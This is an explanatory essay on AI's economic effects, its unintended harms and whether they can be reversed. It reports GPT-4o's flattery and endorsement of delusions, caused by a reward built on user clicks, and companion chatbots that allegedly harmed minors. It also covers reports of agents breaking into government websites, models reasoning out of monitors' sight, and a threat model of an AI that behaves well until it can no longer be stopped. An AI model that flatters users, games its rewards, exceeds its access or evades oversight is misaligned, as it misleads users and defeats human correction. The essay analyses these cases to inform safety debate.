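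Software should be nearly as favourable as mathematics, since programmers can test code at once. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find people who want the product. Under the formula for weak links, a 180% rise in coding would produce a 30% rise in releases if coding made up about 36% of the cost of a release. The study did not estimate this share, so the calculation is only an illustration.

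Another study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026), followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. It reports that the number of proposed code changes per developer doubled and that the share the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that the extra code was not simply bad. But the firm measured output by counting changes, so developers could raise their count by splitting one change into two.

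Anthropic has reported a similar gap between code and results. In an October 2026 securities filing, the company said that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that engineers were contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Yet Anthropic estimated that Claude led only 26% of its AI research and development in August. That share was under 1% in February, so this bottleneck may not last long.

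### Who would get the gains?

The forecasters have also published warnings. Altman concedes that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make AI reliably pursue what people want. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman's essay tries to reassure readers when, in his view, things will go badly by default.

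Amodei's January 2026 essay about his fears, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats his prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. Farm workers replaced by machines could move to factories, but AI may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. Amodei also says sustained growth of 10% to 20% a year may be possible, citing his 2024 essay, but that essay gave 20% as a dream for poor countries, not a figure for the whole world.

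A country can become much richer without most of its people gaining. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share falls from 60% to 45%. Since 1.32 × 0.45 ≈ 0.6, workers as a group earn about what they would have earned anyway. Essentially all of the gain goes to owners of capital, whose income rises by 81%.

Jones replies that a world in which AI changes everything would have an enormous amount to share, and that rich countries already redistribute a great deal. The arithmetic supports him, since a transfer of about 9% of output, roughly the cost of America's pension and health programmes for the old, would restore cognitive workers' income and leave everyone else more than 20% better off. But Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that no government has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.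 When Chinese imports closed American factories after 2000, most people who lost their jobs received little compensation.

Critics often object that economists making such calculations change the technology but assume that everything else survives, including elections, courts and the government's ability to tax. Korinek and colleagues are open to this criticism because they leave politics and the choice of institutions out of their model. The omission matters because the people who would pay for the transfer are those who would have gained power. Amodei himself makes this point, arguing that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for ordinary people and may weaken if that need disappears. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was worth about 2% of American output at its height. Musk's already exceeded that share in early 2026, before most of AI's economic effects had occurred.

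Amodei proposes better data on job losses, large-scale philanthropy and higher taxes on the rich. He tells billionaires that if they do not support a good tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". This argument is strong only while the public has enough power to impose a tax, and he fears it will lose that power. The argument would be stronger if governments passed the tax early, while employers still needed most workers. Jones similarly sees an advantage in the delay that weak links cause, because people can use the time to prepare if the change takes thirty years rather than five.

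Neither answer does much for poor countries. US taxes on American AI companies would fund US programmes, and rich countries gave only about a third of 1% of their national income in foreign aid in 2024. Amodei says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. He hopes that useful technologies will spread through markets, as mobile phones did in Africa. But phones spread because poor people could earn the money to buy them, and automation could remove some of the factory jobs through which countries such as South Korea became rich.

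Some things would also remain scarce. AI might make houses very cheap to build, but it cannot create more beachfront in Sydney. As long as more people want such places than can have them, there has to be a way to decide who gets them, and that is usually money. Musk's prediction that money will become irrelevant therefore fails even if robots make every manufactured good at no cost.

### Life without necessary work

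Musk himself has questioned whether people would want the future he predicts, in which they could have everything they wanted but their jobs would no longer matter (Fortune, 2026). Amodei worries more about income than about whether people's work matters. He points out that most people are not the best in the world at anything, and that this does not seem to bother them. He enjoys video games and cycling up mountains although others do both better. Altman says a farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of today's jobs were games. He hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and has no doubt that the people doing them will find them important.

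Research on unemployment gives both sides some support. Unemployed people are usually much less satisfied with their lives than workers, even after accounting for their lower income. But Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that long-term unemployed Germans became markedly happier when they reached retirement, although their days changed little. Nobody expected them to have a job any more, which suggests that much of the misery of unemployment comes from failing to meet that expectation. However, the retired Germans also had a secure pension. The expectation to work could fade if hardly anyone had a job, but the change would be hardest for people who lost their jobs early, while most of their neighbours still worked.

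## Which unintended effects has AI already had, and which have been undone?

AI companies have reversed some unintended effects within days, usually by restoring an older version of software that ran on their own computers. Effects that users depended on took longer to reverse. AI has also changed how other people work, study and buy things, and those people have mostly had to adapt, because almost nobody expects AI to be withdrawn.

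### A flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost any idea and even supported delusions, and users, AI experts and former executives soon complained, according to VentureBeat (2025). By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the hidden instructions given to the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

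OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to the last stage of training, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The rating combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

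For example, suppose a man asks whether to quit his job to sell candles. The main signal gives an honest answer 8 out of 10 and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9.

| | Main signal | Users' clicks | Total if clicks count for 10% | Total if clicks count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest answer** | 8 | 5 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| **Flattering answer** | 6 | 9 | 6.3 | 7.2 |

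Once clicks count for more than a third of the total, the flattering answer scores higher and training favours it.

OpenAI's tests missed the model's flattery partly because they relied on users' approval. A small number of users had tried the update and seemed to like it, but people often like being flattered. None of the tests required before a launch measured flattery, and the safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision.

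The flattery was unintended, but people had foreseen the danger. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that people sometimes prefer a well-written flattering answer to a correct one, and OpenAI staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o. The company had paid less attention to the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. These details about OpenAI come from the company's own account, which outsiders cannot check against the training data.

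OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it had kept the old version and controlled every copy of the new one. It would not have had that control over an open-weight model. Users had also had no time to build anything that depended on the update. But the rollback did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over sycophantic behaviour even when users like the model.

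### Retiring GPT-4o

GPT-4o itself was much harder to withdraw. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, but reversed the decision within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Some of the paying subscribers who got the model back had grown attached to it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes its style as people-pleasing even without the April update, so these users wanted to keep something close to the behavior that had alarmed others in April.

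This was entrenchment on a small scale. The April update had lasted four days, but GPT-4o had been available for fifteen months, and people had fitted their work and habits to it. OpenAI (2026) says users had asked for more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. As a substitute, the company made its later models friendlier and let users adjust their manner. It gave two weeks' notice in January 2026 and retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

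That may still have been a lot of people, since 0.1% of 500 million is half a million. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some were building their own replacements. The withdrawal was also incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* said customers could still use the model through the API, which lets outside programmers build on OpenAI's models.

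OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after releasing it. Replacing models that often gives users less time to become attached to any one of them, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

### Chatbot companions and children

OpenAI had underestimated how attached people would become to a chatbot, but Character.AI built its business on that attachment. Its service, launched in 2022, lets people create characters with names and personalities and publish them for others to talk to. The company marketed the service as safe for children aged 13 and over.

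The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had warned about this kind of attachment decades earlier. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He wrote in 1976 that even brief contact with such a program could lead ordinary people into delusion.

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself after talking extensively with its chatbots. She alleged that the company had released a reckless product that abused him emotionally and sexually. The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected it, but the judge let the case proceed, according to Futurism's *Billion-Dollar AI Company Gives Up on AGI*. That ruling did not decide whether the allegations were true. In January 2026 Character.AI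 and Google, which had rehired the chatbot company's founders, agreed to settle this case and several others, so no jury will decide whether the chatbots caused Setzer's death. Causation would have been difficult to prove because distressed teenagers may turn to chatbots for comfort, so heavy use could be a symptom of distress as well as a cause.

Futurism's reporters found, independently of the lawsuits, that minors could chat with Character.AI characters that behaved like sexual predators or encouraged eating disorders. The company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, three years after the service launched and a year after Garcia sued.

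Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. The lawsuits were only part of the cause. The company had always struggled to make money and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Character.AI planned to close the service if no buyer appeared (The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale* (2026)).

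In early December, a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney, which had once ordered Character.AI to stop using Disney cartoon characters, bid $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. A Delaware court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

The new owner plans to keep the service running. Character.AI says that users will keep their accounts and their data will move with the platform, but that no under-18 accounts or data will be transferred (Engadget's *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*). Forty-two state attorneys general had tried to block the sale. In a court filing, states said that users had confided suicidal thoughts and eating disorders to the chatbots and that the contract did not require the buyer to delete data on request,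 according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). More than 2.1 million of the 21 million American accounts listed an age under 18. Some of the other accounts may belong to children who lied about their age, which has also been a problem for Australia's social media age limit.

Withdrawal is therefore only partial, because Character.AI has restricted children's use but adults can continue. Removal is in doubt because the most intimate records may pass to a new owner. Repair also looks unlikely. The two sales would raise $44.7 million in cash, less than the $50 million at the low end of the company's range for its debts. Families with unpaid claims would have to compete with its other creditors for that money.

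### When effort stops being a filter

Many institutions never had to limit how much work people sent them, because the work took so long to produce. AI has made it faster to produce. STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. Its public list for the 2027 meeting shows 1,665.

Suppose a researcher values an accepted paper as much as 1,000 hours of work, and writing a paper takes 300 hours. Writing it is then worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance is above 30%. If AI cuts the work to 30 hours, that threshold falls to 3%. Each researcher may be acting sensibly, but reviewers have to read all the extra papers.

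When STOC's committee explained its new rules, it said it expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers and pointed out that two similar conferences had grown by 50% and 66% in a year. It was also concerned that authors would present results they did not understand. It limited each researcher to five papers, made every submission public under its authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but must give the talk themselves, and reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. STOC treats any paper without a video by 16 November as withdrawn, so the number under review may now be lower than 1,665.

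The rules make authors do something that AI cannot yet do for them, but a correct and important proof could be rejected because the person who submitted it cannot explain it. The committee calls the rules experiments and lets both authors and reviewers use AI. In Bergen's terms, the rules are containment, because AI will continue to make papers easy to produce.

Submissions to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, have grown even faster, from 12,000 for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. ICLR reports that about a fifth of the 2026 papers had no author among the conference's reviewers. The organisers rejected a quarter of these without a full review, and the rest were still accepted only about half as often as papers with an author who reviewed. Much of the growth may therefore come from people who add to the reviewers' work without reviewing papers themselves.

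More papers do not necessarily mean lower quality, though. *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* (Feige, 2026), which proposes new rules, says that AI increasingly produces work as good as what the major conferences accept. Apparent surges can also be mistakes. Early in 2026, the physicist Peter Woit thought that the number of papers in his part of theoretical physics had nearly doubled in a year. In a correction to *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026), he wrote that he might have counted papers by the date of their latest revision. By original date, the number of papers in January had risen by only 13%.

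Volunteer software projects have had the same trouble, with less money to deal with it. Jazzband, a group that let every member change its shared code, decided to close in March 2026. Willison (2026) quotes its founder, Jannis Leidel, as writing that only one in ten AI-generated contributions met projects' standards. Leidel added that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had stopped paying people to report security flaws because fewer than 5% of the reports were real.

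### A scoreboard that lost its meaning

The programmer Luke Street set up the hobbyist site decomp.dev in 2024. It was built around its members' effort to take old video games apart and rewrite their source code until it produced exactly the same program as the original. This could take years, and the site showed each project's progress as a percentage.

AI models were of limited use for this work early in 2026 but were much better by the autumn. Street says that using AI well speeds the work up a lot, but he complains that people copied unfinished projects, completed them with AI against the wishes of those who had started them, and rushed out crude versions of the games. Watching the percentage rise once motivated volunteers, but he says it became a "hollow numbers game" (GamesRadar+'s *The community aspect of decompilation has been broken*). Like a thumbs-up in ChatGPT, the percentage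 was a useful measure only while it was hard to raise without doing what it was meant to measure.

In October 2026, Street announced that he would close the public index and leaderboard. He decided against banning AI because he did not think one hobbyist should judge the quality of hundreds of projects. Existing projects will keep their pages, but new ones cannot join, according to Tom's Hardware's *Game decompilation hub freezes leaderboard*.

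Reconstructing a game's source code, which companies often failed to keep, can preserve the game and let people improve it. Fans have extended the calendar in one version of *Animal Crossing* past 2030, when it would otherwise have ended (Engadget's *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*). AI may save more games this way, but fewer people will learn how games work by rebuilding them.

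### Fewer computer science students

Undergraduate enrolment in computer science at American universities fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, and graduate enrolment by more than 10%. Over two years, they fell by 18.4% and 27.1% respectively, according to *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Rembert, 2026). Rembert connects the decline to AI, which has made entry-level programming jobs harder to find.

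AI is probably part of the explanation, especially for undergraduates. But technology companies had already been laying people off, and recent graduates in the subject had an unemployment rate of 7% in 2024, before AI could do most of the programming it does now. Students are also moving to neighbouring subjects. Engineering enrolment rose by more than 6% in 2026 (Higher Ed Dive's *Undergraduate enrollment inched up this fall, while master’s dips 3.7%* (2026)). A year earlier, the National Student Clearinghouse, which collects the figures, had found that students were choosing more applied and data-focused courses.

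For graduate programmes, visas may matter more than AI. The number of foreigners with active visas for master's degrees fell by 15% in a year, while the number with visas for bachelor's degrees held steady, according to Yeni Şafak's *New international student enrollment in US falls 15% this fall* (2026). The timing also suggests that undergraduate and graduate losses have different causes. The two-year totals imply that undergraduate losses grew from about 7% in 2025 to more than 12% in 2026, while graduate losses shrank from nearly 20% to just over 10%. If AI were the main cause of both, both would probably have grown. These figures are preliminary, come from 46% of institutions and do not show foreign students separately, so the final data, due in January, may support a different conclusion.

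The fall may also reverse itself. Matthew Holsapple, who directs research at the Clearinghouse, says that students see the news about layoffs and AI and choose accordingly (KIOS's *More students are going to college. Affordability and workforce training are factors* (2026)). A prediction that programmers will not be needed could therefore leave employers short of them, which is the last of Merton's five reasons why foresight fails. Something similar happened after the dot-com crash of 2000, when the number of Americans earning computer science degrees fell by more than a third between 2004 and 2009, then rose far above its old peak. Demand for programmers recovered then, but it may not this time if AI keeps taking over their work.

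### Dearer phones

AI has also raised the price of phones, including for people who never use AI. AI data centres need large amounts of memory, and chip makers have moved production towards the types data centres buy, which leaves less for phones and computers.

The poorest buyers are likely to lose most. If the memory in each phone costs $10 more, that adds 10% to the price of a $100 phone but only 1% to the price of a $1,000 one. In poor countries a cheap phone is often the only way to get online.

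Nobody intended the memory shortage, but anyone who knew the size of the orders could easily have foreseen it, and analysts were warning of it by late 2025. It should be among the easier effects to reverse, because high prices give chip makers a reason to build factories. Past memory shortages have ended in gluts, as in 2019, when prices collapsed. But new factories take years to build, and if data centres keep buying up the added supply, the shortage could last much longer.

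### Ciphers that nobody could read

Some of AI's unintended effects have been welcome. Amateurs have used general-purpose AI models, which nobody built for codebreaking, to solve historical ciphers.

Ciphers, like old video games, suit AI because a model can try many ideas and discard the failures without asking anyone. A wrong key usually produces nonsense instead of readable sentences. Each solution gives historians a text they could not read before, but it also takes a puzzle away from people who enjoy working on ciphers by hand. Nobody can undo that loss, because a published solution cannot be made secret again.

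## Could the larger effects of AI be reversed?

AI as a whole would be much harder to reverse than a single update to a chatbot. Companies can switch off the models they host, but nobody can recall a model that other people have downloaded, and any model gets harder to give up as people come to depend on it. The most serious fears are that people would lose the ability to reverse anything, either because an AI system suddenly escaped their control or because they gradually handed over their influence. Critics reply that AI spreads slowly enough for people to correct their mistakes.

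### Recalling a model

A company can withdraw a model that it hosts, but the developer of an open-weight model can't find and delete every copy people have downloaded. If the model helps people make poisons, the developer can publish a safer version, but poisoners can keep using the old one. The technology is also unlikely to be uninvented. Knowledge of how to build a weapon can be lost as its designers retire or forget, but a stored model will still run decades from now on any suitable computer.

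Withdrawal can be slow even when the users are law-abiding companies. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. In August, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure leaves out companies that run the models on their own machines. American models can cost up to 30 times as much, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026).

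House chairmen warned that removing Chinese open-weight AI models later would take years (The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). They want to bar the models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Cursor has told the committees that it will explore phasing the models out because of "geopolitical risk" (Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*). A company that does this has to adapt another model to the same work and test it again.

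Uren finds the report vague about the security risks, since hidden flaws could exist in any AI system, but he likes its proposal for a national programme to build American open-weight models. Good substitutes helped end the use of CFCs and would probably help here too, but they would also add to the number of released models that nobody can withdraw.

### Undoing a single action

Many companies now use AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as email and databases. An agent may have permission to delete a file that nobody could recover. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes sorting agents' actions into five classes and giving agents less freedom as the actions get harder to undo.

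| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| **No effect** | Reading a file | Act freely |
| **Restorable** | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| **Compensable** | Making a booking that can be cancelled for a small fee | Ask first, or stay within a budget |
| **Hard to recover** | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
| **Irreversible** | Sending private data to a stranger | Never act without permission |

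They tested a version of this scheme on recordings of an AI agent at work, some of which included attacks by outsiders. In 29 attacks, they could identify the action that served the attacker. Their system would have asked permission before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes something. The difference came entirely from treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. Both systems would also have interrupted harmless tasks an average of about 1.6 times per task, and people who get that many requests may start to approve them without looking.

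The classes are hard to apply consistently. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft ratings with an AI assistant's help, he agreed with only 75 and thought 67 of the actions were harder to undo than rated. Whether an action can be undone often depends on details. For example, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

Undoing an action can also do new damage. In one test, an agent made a mistake while editing a file, and a colleague then changed another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the mistake and the colleague's work. Entrenchment causes the same problem on a larger scale.

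Small risks also add up when agents act very often, as they do with repeated draws from Bostrom's urn. A million actions, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, would together have a 63% chance of causing at least one. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) concludes that people should keep authority over every irreversible decision. That rule helps only if someone can recognise those decisions in advance, and a change that builds up over decades may not involve any single irreversible decision.

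### Losing control slowly

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues made the fullest case that such a change could happen in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system seizing it. Companies and governments serve people reasonably well today partly because they need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate.

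If AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most of this work, an employer who keeps human staff will lose business to one who doesn't, and a country that keeps human officers may fear a rival whose AI officers are faster. Each replacement will make sense to whoever decides on it. But as institutions need people less, they will have less reason to look after them, and strikes and tax revolts will lose their force. People could still vote, but a government that got most of its money from AI companies would have more reason to please the companies.

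People have usually corrected one institution with another, as when voters made governments restrain factory owners. Kulveit and colleagues think this remedy could fail because the economy, the state and culture would all change together. Companies could spend AI profits on lobbying, and AI could produce much of the news and entertainment that shapes what voters want. People's loss of influence would become permanent once they had no realistic way to regain it.

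It is hard to say when people would try to stop a gradual loss of influence to AI. If their influence fell by 5% a year, they would have about 60% of it left after ten years and 21% after thirty, though no single year would look like a disaster. The decline would be easier to miss because nobody can measure influence this precisely. Each year would also bring cheaper goods or better medicine, which people would have to give up to reverse the change.

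Oil-rich states offer some evidence, since their governments depend little on taxing their people. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on taxpayers, though Norway still relies on its people's work for nearly everything else.

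A common objection to Kulveit's argument is that people with trustworthy AI advisers could ask where a policy was leading and vote against it. This would help, but knowing about a problem is not enough when nobody can solve it alone. Many students would prefer a world without TikTok but won't leave the app while their friends are there. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower people, since they may keep the right and the means to change their minds. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain how those means would disappear.

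### Losing control suddenly

The older fear is that people will suddenly lose control of AI. Developers might build a system that can plan over long periods but has learned a goal they did not intend, as the boat that circled for points did on a trivial scale. More money, more computing power and not being switched off are useful for almost any goal, so a capable enough system might behave well while people could still stop it and act against them once they couldn't. Developers normally learn from a technology's failures and improve it, but this failure would take away their power to make changes.

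Some evidence supports parts of this argument. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* mentions reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had unexpectedly broken into American and Australian government websites. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, accepts that more capable models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Neither report shows that a system could hold off everyone who tried to shut it down.

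Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence for every step from a first failure to a permanent catastrophe. Someone who predicts human extinction, for example, has to explain why no group anywhere would survive and adapt. The argument that AI will cause a sudden loss is much less certain than the argument that it will cause serious accidents, but waiting for proof would do the most harm if the loss were sudden.

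### Is there time to correct mistakes?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there is usually time to notice harm from AI and respond. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from the much slower work of building products and changing how organisations operate. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades as well, most slowly where mistakes could kill people.

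They also doubt that governments can keep dangerous AI from people who would misuse it, since one leaked model would defeat the attempt. They would rather make society resilient, so that it can absorb misuse and accidents. A model can't always detect whether an email it writes is for marketing or fraud, but the recipient's spam filter may catch the fraud whichever model wrote it. Trying to keep AI from misusers could also leave a few companies in control of it, and a failure at one of them would then affect everyone.

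Resilience is a good answer to the recall problem, because it works even if nobody can delete the copies. It helps less against a harm that society can't recover from. Slow adoption doesn't guarantee correction either. Leaded petrol took decades to spread and decades more to withdraw, and the harm Kulveit and colleagues fear is itself a slow decline.

The argument from slow adoption also doesn't cover the AI companies themselves, which can use a new model to develop the next one without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads has risen rapidly, which suggests that AI companies can adopt new models very quickly. Most of the recent proposals for limits are aimed at this stage.

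### Proposals to limit the pace

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how far AI may exceed human ability (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The day before, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested tying limits to a measure of model intelligence. He argued that AI could bring fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that these could outpace improvements in monitoring (Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*).

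He uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower values mean better predictions. If a model gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, their geometric mean is ¼ and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

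Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures, but he thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit on its own. It takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. IT之家 gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, with scores from an index that combines many tests of ability:

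| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure and would rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies might also spend the waiting time finding better training methods. Kaplan would combine several measures, including direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and have outside auditors work inside the companies.

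Other critics doubt that the proposal would limit anything. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's statement, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. According to UA.News, OpenAI did not explain what part governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also be an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful.

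Anthropic's record shows how weak voluntary limits can be. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision when more than a thousand people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). In November Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next major model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check the new one, and that the company alone decides when the delay ends.

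Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. He still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wishes Amodei would say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, questions the value of a lead, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If leads shrink that quickly, giving up safety rules to extend one achieves little. But for the same reason, a limit on American companies alone would delay dangerous abilities only briefly.

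Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a draft, goes further: it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Mowshowitz favours embedded evaluators, but says companies that have already promised them employee-like access have not fully provided it.

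On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger AI poses to humanity (Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). Even if they won, the court's order would bind only those five companies and would not affect models people have already downloaded.

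### Can AI repair older damage?

Optimists add that slowing AI would delay tools for repairing the harm that earlier technologies did. Their best example is the search for new antibiotics. In 2020 Jonathan Stokes and colleagues trained a model on 2,335 molecules, each labelled by whether it stopped *E. coli* from growing, and used it to search a library of about 6,000 compounds. They found halicin, once a candidate diabetes drug, which cleared a highly resistant infection in mice. In 2025 Aarti Krishnan and colleagues used AI to design new molecules. One worked in mice against drug-resistant gonorrhoea and another against MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*.

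These experiments show that AI can find antibiotics that kill resistant bacteria in animals, but not that the drugs are safe and effective in people. No regulator has yet approved an antibiotic discovered this way. Money is also an obstacle. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy less than a year later, because hospitals keep such drugs in reserve and buy little of them. AI makes the search cheaper but doesn't increase those sales. Bacteria can also evolve resistance to the new drugs.

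AI has also helped with plastic waste. In 2022 Hongyuan Lu and colleagues used machine learning to choose mutations for an enzyme that digests PET, the plastic in drinks bottles. The improved enzyme almost completely broke down samples from 51 used PET containers within a week at about 50°C. That could make recycling easier, but the enzyme works in a warm tank, so people would have to collect the plastic first, and they can't use it on the fragments already scattered through the sea.
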